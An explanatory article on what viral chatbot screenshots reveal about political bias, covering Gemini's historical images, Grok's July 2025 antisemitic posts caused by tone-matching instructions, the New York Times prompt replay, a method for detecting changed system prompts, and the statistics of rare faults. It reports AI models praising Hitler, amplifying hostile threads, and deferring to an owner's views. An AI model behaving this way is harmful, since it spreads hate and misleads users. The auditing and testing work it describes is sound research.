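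The last two rows of the table show a remedy. A language model used Wikipedia passages to add facts about who had taken part in the event to the request. Accuracy then rose above its starting level, even with a diversity instruction in place. Telling the language model to "think step by step" helped less, because it could infer that only men had been present and still plan how to add women.

Wan and colleagues could not test Gemini because Google had turned off its ability to generate images of people. Their results show that a diversity instruction can cause this kind of error in other image generators, but not how often it did so in Gemini.

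*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) tested nine image models for both too much and too little diversity. It used 60 requests, of which 20 left race and gender open ("farmer"), 20 implied a gender ("pope") and 20 implied a race ("samurai"), and collected 100 images per request from each model. Nearly all the models, including Google's Imagen 3, rarely showed people whose race or gender did not fit the request, but they showed too little variety when the request left room for it. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, with the most variety but also more errors like Gemini's.

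The team then tried several ways to add variety to Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures. Steering them towards a random race or gender produced misplaced diversity, much as Gemini had. The best results for both accuracy and variety came from having a language model first decide which attributes the request left open and then rewrite it accordingly. The harm therefore comes from rewriting a request without regard to its subject, not from rewriting itself.

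*Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) argues mathematically that accuracy and fairness trade off against each other. This is compatible with Friedrich and colleagues' result, because the argument limits how accurate and fair a model can be at the same time, and a model well below that limit can still improve on both.

For many historical scenes, it is uncertain who would have been present. *Synthetic History* (2025) compares generated scenes with a language model's estimates of who would plausibly have been there, and treats those estimates as a rough guide rather than a historical record. Images of popes and US presidents are easier to score because there are complete lists of who held those offices.

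### What the images show about Gemini's politics

Google chose to show a range of people. It still called this "generally a good thing" in its first apology, and Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, wrote that the company would continue to do it for open-ended requests. People who object to that choice on political grounds are objecting to something Google intended. The historical images are harder to explain as political bias, because a picture of a Black Nazi soldier doesn't clearly serve any side's politics. Robertson objected from the left that the images of senators erased a real history of race and gender discrimination.

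The screenshots are good evidence of a missing safeguard. One image of an Asian Founding Father shows that the product did not reliably check whether variety suited the subject, even if most other images were fine. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the episode mostly on "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*). Testing a few requests for popes and Vikings before the launch would probably have exposed the problem.

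The images are weak evidence about Gemini's text answers. If Google was rewriting image requests, a question about tax policy would not have gone through that step. Raghavan described the app as separate from Google's underlying models, though Google had an interest in presenting the fault as contained. Critics such as the technology blogger Ben Thompson blamed Google's culture, which could also affect text. Showing that it did would require testing the text, as researchers have since done with matched requests.

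In the same appearance, Brin also commented on Gemini's text answers. He said that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases" and had not intended it, and that ChatGPT and Grok would also produce some answers that feel far left if anyone tested them deeply. His comments are more relevant to Gemini's politics than any of the images, but they are one person's impression, unsupported by any count of answers.

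### The images in US procurement rules

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), cites the images without naming Gemini. It describes "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings because its training had put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Google said instead that it had wanted both diversity and accuracy, but had failed to allow for cases where diverse images would be inaccurate.

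The order also cites a model's text answer that a user should not misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The New Republic's *AI Doesn’t Spout MAGA Propaganda. No Wonder Donald Trump Hates It* traces that answer to Gemini too. Its columnist tried several chatbots in 2025 and found that both faults were gone. Black Vikings no longer appeared, and it was hard to get an image of an American who was not blond.

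The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting responses towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Under the second principle, developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order defines a language model as one that responds in natural language, so its main rule doesn't cover stand-alone image generators, even though its first example concerns images.

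The White House budget office issued the guidance in December 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the office's director, tells agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

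An agency may also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, and Vought gives pairs of requests on political topics as an example. The guidance doesn't prescribe a test or a pass mark. Agencies need to apply it to image generators only "where practicable". The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

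Later documents have given the government new powers but no standard test for bias. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, wrote a contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Earlier drafts had banned embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the final version drops this language and requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually. The government may run its own automated assessments for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The provisions Will quotes set no method or threshold for the assessments.

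The Pentagon followed with a memo dated 20 October. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but that the memo's templates let each part of the department choose which documents to demand. Under Vought's minimum requirements, a vendor can sell the government a chatbot without testing it on any matched pairs of requests.

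## Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

xAI published the instructions it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, whereas Google never published the instructions behind the Gemini images. Journalists later measured how much Grok's instructions affected its political answers.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok in November 2023 as an alternative to chatbots that Musk considered left-leaning. Grok has its own app, but people on X (formerly Twitter) can also write "@grok" in a post and get a short public reply.

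### The posts and the shutdown

In June 2025 Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published system prompt over that holiday weekend. New lines instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Both instructions were in place by about 6 July.

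Users soon noticed a tilt to the right in Grok's replies. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply in which Grok said electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. In *No, Grok, No*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the follow-up, in which the same user asked about electing more Republicans and Grok answered that this "isn't inherently bad". The replies to this one pair of matched questions show a plain political slant before the antisemitic posts that made the news.

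At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, xAI updated the code behind Grok's replies on X. It was already morning in Poland, and Polish users noticed the change first. *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, contrasts a neutral reply about Polish politics on 7 July with an obscene one about a politician on 8 July.

Around 8 a.m. Pacific time on 8 July, a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg celebrated the deaths of children in a Texas flood. Users tagged Grok, which linked the surname to a supposed pattern of Jewish extremism. When someone asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with this, Grok named Adolf Hitler. In other replies it called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain.

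xAI switched off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m., a little over 16 hours after the update. That evening Grok's account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports. The "politically incorrect" line also disappeared from the published prompt late that day, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July as planned. Late on Friday 11 July it apologized for the "horrific behavior" and published an explanation.

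The screenshots are not in doubt, because the posts were public and xAI admitted to them. But xAI did not publish how many replies Grok wrote that day or how many were antisemitic. 80,000 Hours points out that Grok was inconsistent, at one point praising Hitler and then calling him a genocidal monster when asked a follow-up, and that the praise spread much further. Mowshowitz adds that Grok did not produce right-wing propaganda in every context, such as when it blamed Trump for cuts to the National Weather Service.

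### Which instructions were responsible

Many observers blamed the published line about politically incorrect claims. The line was new and its subject was relevant to the posts, and its removal that evening looked like an admission that it had caused them. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

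xAI gave a different explanation. The update on 7 July had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's input. *Groks instructies*, a web page that reprints xAI's statement, lists 11 of them. To find out which ones mattered, the company ran ablations, tests that remove part of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the three that xAI blamed, which told Grok to:

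- speak bluntly, without worrying about offending the politically correct
- match the post's tone, language and context in the reply
- sound human and engaging, without repeating what was already in the post

Most of the others look harmless, such as an instruction to reply in the same language as the post.

The timing supports xAI's account, because the published line permitting politically incorrect statements had been in force for at least a day before the update without producing praise of Hitler. The line also came back after xAI removed it from Grok 3's prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reported that Grok 4's prompt still permitted such statements, and MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the same wording in a prompt from mid-July. The line was therefore probably not enough to cause the posts by itself.

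The new line may still have contributed, because the old instructions were used together with it and xAI did not report testing them without it. The observers were also nearly right, since one of the three instructions that xAI blamed is a cruder version of the line they suspected, without the published version's requirement for evidence.

xAI's tests are hard to evaluate because the company did not release the number of trials or how often each version produced hateful replies. Ablations can also mislead. If either of two instructions is enough to make a reply hostile, removing just one changes nothing, so both look innocent. If the hostility requires both, removing either one stops it, and both look guilty. Telling these cases apart means testing combinations, and 11 instructions that can each be present or absent give 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations. xAI would not have needed to try them all,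 but its statement does not make clear whether the three instructions did their damage separately or together.

xAI's account also has a gap. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange that he places before the Hitler posts. In it, Grok told a user that Jewish executives dominate the Hollywood studios and repeated theories about why they would promote subversive themes. If Grok wrote this before 11 p.m. on 7 July, the old instructions cannot have caused it. A user, Wyatt Walls, pointed to a larger edit two days before the scandal that had removed warnings to be careful with X posts and web search results. A chatbot that treats X posts as reliable could easily pick up antisemitic theories from them.

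Outsiders who read xAI's published prompts could not have found the instructions that the company blamed for the posts. The programmer Willison notes in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending people does not appear in the history of those prompts. In May 2025, xAI had promised to publish its prompts after what it called an unauthorized change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. In February, an xAI employee had told Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation.

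After these earlier episodes, it was reasonable to suspect deliberate manipulation in July. But the February instruction named the people it protected, and the one in May directed Grok to a particular political topic. None of the 11 instructions in July mentions Jews, Hitler or a political party. Musk clearly wanted Grok to give more right-wing answers, but there is no good evidence that anyone at xAI wanted it to praise Hitler.

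### How matching the tone amplifies a hostile thread

When someone tags Grok on X, the model receives the post, earlier posts in the thread and xAI's instructions. If the thread begins with an insult about a Jewish surname, a model told to reflect the tone of the post will tend to write something similarly insulting. The instruction to be engaging and human also makes a refusal or a dry correction less likely. The ban on repeating information could make things worse, because the model may add a new insult to avoid repeating earlier ones.

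Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread. When the next user asks a leading question, Grok receives the original insult and its own agreement, and is again told to match the tone. After a few rounds, a sneer about a surname can become praise for Hitler. xAI similarly found that the instructions made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already triggered, "including any hate speech in the same X thread", and prioritize following earlier posts over responding responsibly or refusing.

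The instruction to match a thread's tone also helps to explain why Grok's politics varied between threads. Mowshowitz mentions that Grok rejected genocidal "solutions" when a Jewish user asked. But if tone-matching were the whole explanation, hostile left-wing threads should have drawn equally hostile left-wing replies. xAI did not report comparing Grok's replies to hostile left-wing and right-wing threads. The instruction about offending people who are politically correct may have made right-wing abuse more likely.

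After the first screenshots spread, users deliberately made the problem worse by competing to get the most shocking reply. Mowshowitz warns that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show everything the user asked for. 80,000 Hours suggests that Grok may also have made it worse by searching X for current discussion, finding its own viral posts and copying the persona. Nobody outside xAI can check whether this happened on 8 July, but something similar happened with Grok 4 a few days later.

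### The instructions or the model

xAI's statement called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". Musk's comments were less consistent. He first described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts" and then, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, blamed "a system prompt regression". But on 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the model as it stands before post-training. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes the post, in which Musk also complained that it was hard to avoid both "woke" answers and MechaHitler.

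Both accounts could be right, because new instructions can trigger behaviour that training had made possible. xAI explained what changed on the night of 7 July, while Musk explained why it was hard to find a prompt that produced the politics he wanted.

Some evidence supports xAI's account. The company reported that no other service using its models was affected, and Mowshowitz knew of no reports of problems in Grok's private chat. If the private chat used the same model as the public replies, the fault must have been in something specific to those replies.

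Other, less clear evidence suggests that training may have played a part. On 8 July, Grok's account posted that xAI could quickly "update the model where training could be improved". 80,000 Hours cites signs that xAI had quietly put a new reasoning model on X that weekend. Mowshowitz thought the published line could not have had such an effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had given Grok extra training on selected examples. One theory was emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in a narrow area, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly elsewhere too. But Mowshowitz was writing before xAI disclosed the old instructions, so his doubts about the published line do not rule out those instructions as the cause.

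Three comparisons, all using the threads from 8 July, would help to settle the question:

- **The same Grok model with and without the old instructions.** If the hateful replies stop when the instructions are gone, the instructions triggered them. xAI reports that it deleted the instructions, replayed the threads and confirmed that the problem was gone.
- **An earlier Grok model with the old instructions.** If it stays civil, recent training made the newer model more vulnerable.
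- **Other companies' models with the old instructions.** If they also praise Hitler, the instructions are enough to corrupt an ordinary model. If only Grok does, its training is partly to blame.

xAI published no results for an earlier Grok model or for rival models. Its replay is good evidence that the instructions were the trigger, if its account is accurate, but it does not show that the model played no part. Anyone can now give the instructions to another company's model, though without xAI's code and the exact input that Grok received, the test would only be approximate.

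### The New York Times replay

The New York Times tested more broadly how much xAI's instructions had changed Grok's politics. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through the API under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The study examined thousands of answers, according to WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station.

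By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (FlowingData, 2025) quotes the Times as saying that answers to about a third of the questions "had moved to the left". The Decoder's description of answers on social topics such as abortion and discrimination, that they "still leaned left", does not convey this leftward shift. In total, at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, so a single average would hide much of the movement.

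heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers had become steadily more conservative since May, except that the first update after the Hitler posts moved them clearly to the left. xAI reversed that shift within days. On 11 July it told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July it restored Grok's permission to be politically incorrect.

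Two questions show how far individual answers moved:

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Prompt of 16 May: could not say "without neutral statistics" | Prompt of 6 July: the left, judging by the number of incidents |
| How many genders are there? | 8 July: "potentially infinite" | 11 July: two, and the earlier idea was "subjective fluff" |

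Grok's answer to the violence question had annoyed Musk in June, when it told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly". The Decoder notes that several studies support that claim. The July answer counted incidents instead of deaths, so the two answers used different measures. In another case, Grok had named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns.

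As a control, the Times put the questions to "Unprompted Grok", its name for a version for businesses that has no such instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. This is strong evidence that the system prompt caused much of the slant in the public version, and Musk's public promises suggest that at least some of it was intentional. A screenshot of the violence answer could not have shown the effect of the prompt or the contrast with the unprompted version.

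The leftward movement on social questions shows that a prompt does not give precise control over a model's politics. The AI researcher who posts as Roon, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that a prompt can push a model to the right but leaves it full of contradictions, because its overall worldview comes from training. Roon thought the model should instead be trained on thousands of carefully written answers to touchy questions. The Times's results fit that argument and give some support to Musk's complaint that he could not fix everything with the prompt. They do not suggest that the model itself was extreme, since it was fairly neutral without the prompt.

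However, the replay cannot explain the Hitler posts. Survey questions sent through the API do not include a hostile thread for the model to imitate, and the published prompts for early July did not contain the instructions that xAI later blamed. A model could pass all 41 questions and still praise Hitler when replying to a troll.

### Detecting a changed prompt from outside

The Times could replay Grok's prompts because they were available. When a company keeps its prompt secret, outsiders have to infer any changes to it from the chatbot's answers. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) tested a way to do this, adapted from a method for detecting copied system prompts.

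An auditor asks a chatbot a fixed set of questions several times each, and does the same again later. Software converts every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor averages the vectors in each batch, giving μ₁ and μ₂, and calculates their cosine similarity:

s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (|μ₁| |μ₂|).

A value of 1 means that the two averages point in exactly the same direction. Because a chatbot's answers vary anyway, the similarity will usually be a little below 1 even if nothing has changed, so the auditor needs to know how low it could fall by chance. For each question, the software pools the old and new answers, splits them at random into two batches and recalculates the similarity, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits give a similarity as low as the real one, the auditor concludes that the prompt has changed.

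Kröger and Barkett tried this with prompts that gave a model religious beliefs, and with prompts that gave it a belief in a conspiracy theory but told it not to mention that belief. They then wrote a version of Grok 4's long published prompt with a conservative Christian worldview. In each experiment, some comparisons used the same prompt twice to check for false alarms.

| Change to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
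|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian worldview | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

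The conspiracy results are the most impressive, because the questions were about politics in general and never mentioned the theories. The perfect score for Grok 4 shows only that the method can reliably detect one fairly blunt change, since all 37 detections involve the same altered prompt, which the researchers invented. Kröger and Barkett could not test the prompt behind an earlier Grok incident because xAI had never released it.

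The method detects a change but not its direction or importance. Even spelling mistakes in a system prompt can trigger a detection. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. An auditor who ran the test every day with a 5 per cent threshold would expect about 18 a year from a chatbot that never changed. Each alarm would need a follow-up, such as reading the answers or asking a set of political questions like the Times's.

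An auditor's findings in July 2025 would also have depended on where they sampled Grok's output. xAI says that the faulty update affected only Grok's replies on X. An auditor sampling those replies could probably have detected a change within hours, well before the shutdown, but one using the API would have found nothing.

### How the name came back through web search

Grok 4, a new model, was also calling itself MechaHitler within days of its launch. In a 15 July statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI explained that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet. It found the viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and used that in its answer.

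xAI fixed this by adding another instruction. For questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, the new prompt warned that third-party sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted" and told the model to avoid searching. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

A related problem affected political answers. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The Decoder reports that Grok's visible reasoning on a question about US immigration policy included a search for Musk's views. A question about the best type of mango did not prompt such a search. The published system prompt had not instructed Grok to consult Musk, and it called for sources representing all sides. xAI responded by instructing Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs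 of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

A screenshot of Grok 4 giving its surname as Hitler could therefore be genuine without being new evidence about the model's politics. It would mostly reflect publicity about an older version's posts on 8 July, so counting it as a separate case of antisemitism would mean counting the same incident twice.

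## What can be inferred from a screenshot

The public saw ChatGPT's refusal to praise Trump, Gemini's images of popes and Grok's praise of Hitler because somebody thought each one was worth posting. Such outputs are a very unusual sample of what a chatbot produces, and what can be inferred from them depends on how they were selected.

### From one reply to a viral post

Many people try the same request on a chatbot, often because they have heard that it gives odd results. Most get a dull reply and forget it. A few get something striking, and some of them post it. The platform's ranking software then shows some posts to far more people than others, and viewers choose which to pass on. Some viewers try the request themselves, which restarts the cycle. A balanced reply can drop out at any of these stages.

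During the dispute over the Trump poem, Semafor pointed out that a ChatGPT answer goes to only one person, while social media gives the most divisive material the widest audience. A screenshot lets the user post that private answer on social media.

Research on ordinary political posts suggests which screenshots are likely to spread. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each extra word referring to the other political side, such as an opponent's name, was associated with about 67 per cent higher odds of a share, compared with 14 per cent for a negative word. Words about the poster's own side made no significant difference. The pattern was similar for liberals and conservatives. A conservative's complaint that ChatGPT flatters Biden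 refers to the other side, so it has the feature that best predicted sharing.

These are correlations from the years before the 2020 election, and they may not hold everywhere. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement* reports that after Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukrainians engaged more with posts expressing solidarity than with hostile posts about Russians. The evidence that negative wording causes people to click is better, though the effect is small. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used 12,448 experiments in which the website Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, which would take the average rate from 1.39 to about 1.42 per cent.

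Ranking software also affects which posts people see. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's ranking software from 11 to 27 February 2023, the month in which the Trump poem spread. For each of 806 users, the study compared the first ten tweets the software chose with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The political tweets the software chose expressed more anger than the political tweets in the most recent set, by 0.75 standard deviations, which is a large difference. Users also said they wanted to see the software's political picks less. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, but the study compared two sets of tweets for the same people.

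Even people who dispute a screenshot can help spread it by replying. A screenshot that half its viewers think is unfair will attract a lot of replies. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X's ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

### What chance alone can produce

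Suppose a chatbot has no preference between politicians A and B, and refuses to write a poem about either one 30 per cent of the time. Ten thousand people each ask it for one poem about A and one about B.

| Result | Probability | Expected number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Writes both poems | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 4,900 |
| Refuses A, writes for B | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 2,100 |
| Writes for A, refuses B | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 2,100 |
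| Refuses both | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 900 |

So 42 per cent of these people get a pair of replies that looks biased. Suppose A's supporters already suspect the chatbot, so one in 100 of the people who see A refused post the result, but only one in 1,000 of those who see B refused do. That gives 21 posts against A and about two against B, before any ranking software has widened the gap. A's supporters might see only the posts against A. They would be wrong to conclude from these that the chatbot favours B, even though every screenshot would be genuine.

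A biased chatbot that refuses A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent of the time produces "refuses A, writes for B" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes it almost four times as likely to produce that result as the fair one. Someone who tries the two requests once and gets this result therefore has some evidence of bias. The same result is much weaker evidence for someone who sees it on social media, because if 10,000 people try the requests, somebody will almost certainly get it and post it, whichever chatbot they are using.

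Repeating the requests solves this problem, as long as the tester counts every reply. Suppose the tester asks for each poem 20 times, each time in a new conversation. The fair chatbot will refuse each politician about six times, and a gap of seven or more refusals will appear in about one test in 40. The biased chatbot will typically refuse A 18 times and B twice. If those 20 refusals were spread randomly across the 40 requests, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in two million tests.

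Twenty repetitions are too few to detect subtler differences reliably. If the true refusal rates were 60 and 30 per cent, a typical result would be 12 refusals against six, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. A tester would need about 42 requests for each politician to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference.

Real models can give different replies to the same request. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each at various temperatures, and had another model grade each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests drew replies with different grades, though some of this variation came from inconsistent grading. For Meta's Llama model at a temperature of 1, a single reply matched the verdict from repeated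 sampling 90.3 per cent of the time, and using three replies raised this to about 95 per cent.

Llama's replies varied mostly on borderline requests. For 89 per cent of the requests involving copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same grade, whereas at least 16 did for every request about self-harm. Larsen did not test political requests. Praise for a politician is harmless, but a model trained to avoid politics may well treat it as borderline, and a single try is least reliable for borderline requests.

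### Rare faults and missing denominators

If a chatbot makes a particular error once in a million replies, a billion replies will contain about 1,000 examples, enough for nearly three new screenshots a day for a year. A reader who saw all 1,000 still could not tell how common the error was without knowing how many replies the chatbot had produced.

Companies rarely publish the figures needed to judge how common a bad answer is, but Google gave one in May 2024, after embarrassing screenshots of AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above its search results. In *AI Overviews*, Google reported content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. At that upper limit, a billion such queries would still produce about 140 violations. The figure covers only policy violations, such as harmful or obscene content. Google gave no rate for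 ordinary mistakes, saying only that accuracy was on a par with that of an older search feature.

Viral screenshots resemble the reports of side effects that doctors and patients send to drug regulators unprompted. Such reports can reveal a danger that the trials missed, but nobody knows how many people took the drug and reported nothing. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using the rate of these reports to state how common a side effect is. The same caution makes sense when using screenshots to judge how often a chatbot gives biased answers. Screenshots are also selected in a way that side-effect reports usually are not, because people compete to post the most shocking answer.

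### What a test without failures can miss

Systematic studies have the opposite weakness. They count every reply, but they usually collect too few to find a rare fault.

If a fault occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

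*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of operations. The rule works well when n is above about 30. For a test of 1,350 items with no failures, the limit is about 3/1,350, or one in 450.

If the true rate is one in 10,000, the test has an 87 per cent chance of finding nothing, but if a million users each send one similar request, about 100 of them will see the fault. A developer who wanted to rule out a rate above one in a million would need 3 million trials without a failure. The limit is only an upper bound, and the actual rate could be far lower or even zero.

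The rule also holds only if the test requests resemble what users ask, and users can ask things that testers don't expect. Google had tested AI Overviews with samples of typical queries, attempts to provoke failures and a share of live traffic. It still missed the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which hardly anyone had asked before. The web contained little serious writing on the subject, so the summary relied on a satirical article. After the screenshot went viral, many more people asked the question. A fault can therefore become more frequent after it goes viral, even if the product hasn't changed.

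In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to forecast the risk of failure across many more requests than were tested. Many requests that a model nearly always handles safely still have a small chance of failure, often below 1 per cent. The team estimated that chance for each request instead of recording a single pass or fail. They then measured how the highest values rose as they included more requests, and extended the trend to a much larger number. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

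Those forecasts concerned instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. A developer could try the same method on a rare political failure, such as praise for a dictator. But the method would be too coarse for comparing how a chatbot treats two parties, because an error of a factor of ten would hide a difference that matters, such as 30 per cent against 60.

### Fakes, crops and hidden instructions

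This arithmetic assumes that the screenshot is real. Faking one takes five minutes and basic image-editing skills, according to MakeUseOf, which showed a real ChatGPT conversation next to a doctored one. Jordan News' *Investigation Flags ChatGPT on Fake News* describes tests by the German newsroom CORRECTIV in which ChatGPT itself produced realistic false reports, including a fabricated screenshot of a news article open in a web browser.

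Real and fake examples mix easily. In the AI Overviews episode, one news report combined a real output with one that Google says was fake. On 28 May 2024, The New Daily (2024), an Australian news site, reported that the feature had advised jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge as a treatment for depression and eating rocks for their nutritional value. In the post that Quartz dates to 30 May, Google complained of "a very large number of faked screenshots" and said that dangerous results about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars had never appeared. It accepted that the rock advice was real, along with a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza.

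Google had an interest in denying the worst examples and published no search records to support its denial. However, it admitted to other embarrassing results in the same post, which makes the denial more believable. It also encouraged people who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves. Doing so is useful if the result appears, but a failed search proves little. Google had also made more than a dozen changes to the system and removed some results, so a real fault could have disappeared before anyone checked.

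Developers have good reason to respond quickly to a viral screenshot. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, Willison reports hearing that they talk internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose biggest risk is an embarrassing picture. The best time to check a screenshot is therefore within hours of its appearance, before the company has responded.

A genuine screenshot can also mislead by leaving things out. Someone might ask a chatbot to play a partisan character, then crop out that request and show only the next question and answer. Settings are even harder to spot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* explains that users can store instructions that ChatGPT will consider in all their chats. A user who stored "never praise Republicans" could open a new chat, ask for a poem about Trump and screenshot the refusal without cropping anything. A user who had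 forgotten an old instruction could do the same by accident.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* promotes web links to conversations as a replacement for screenshots. A link is harder to fake because OpenAI hosts the page, and it lets readers see more than one exchange. But readers cannot see the user's custom instructions, which may be the reason for a strange answer. The best check is for someone else to send the same request from a new account.

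When Grok replies publicly on X, the material users have shown it can be fake. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *Fake New York Post Headlines From Parody Rabbi Account* (2026) described a parody account that baited the chatbot with posts made to look like screenshots of *New York Post* headlines, with captions asking Grok whether the story was real. An authentic reply to such a post could still be weak evidence of how Grok handles real news.

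### When one output is enough

A single authentic output can disprove a claim that something never happens. If a company promises that its chatbot will not invent crimes by real people, one invented crime refutes the promise, however many other outputs contain none. Similarly, one Gemini image of an Asian Founding Father was enough to reveal a missing safeguard. Some outputs, such as praise for Hitler, are unacceptable even once. But most accusations of political slant are about a tendency, which a single output cannot establish.

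A screenshot is much stronger evidence when other people reproduce the result, especially if they vary the request. The Decoder's *Meta AI chatbot fabricates sexual harassment allegations against US politicians* describes how the magazine *City & State* obtained a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot invented a scandal in response to a lawmaker's name and the words "sexual harassment". The magazine then tried the names of more than a dozen lawmakers, from both parties and of different genders, and got similar inventions for most of them. This confirmed that the fault was real and common, and made it unlikely that the chatbot was targeting one party, as the screenshot alone could have suggested.

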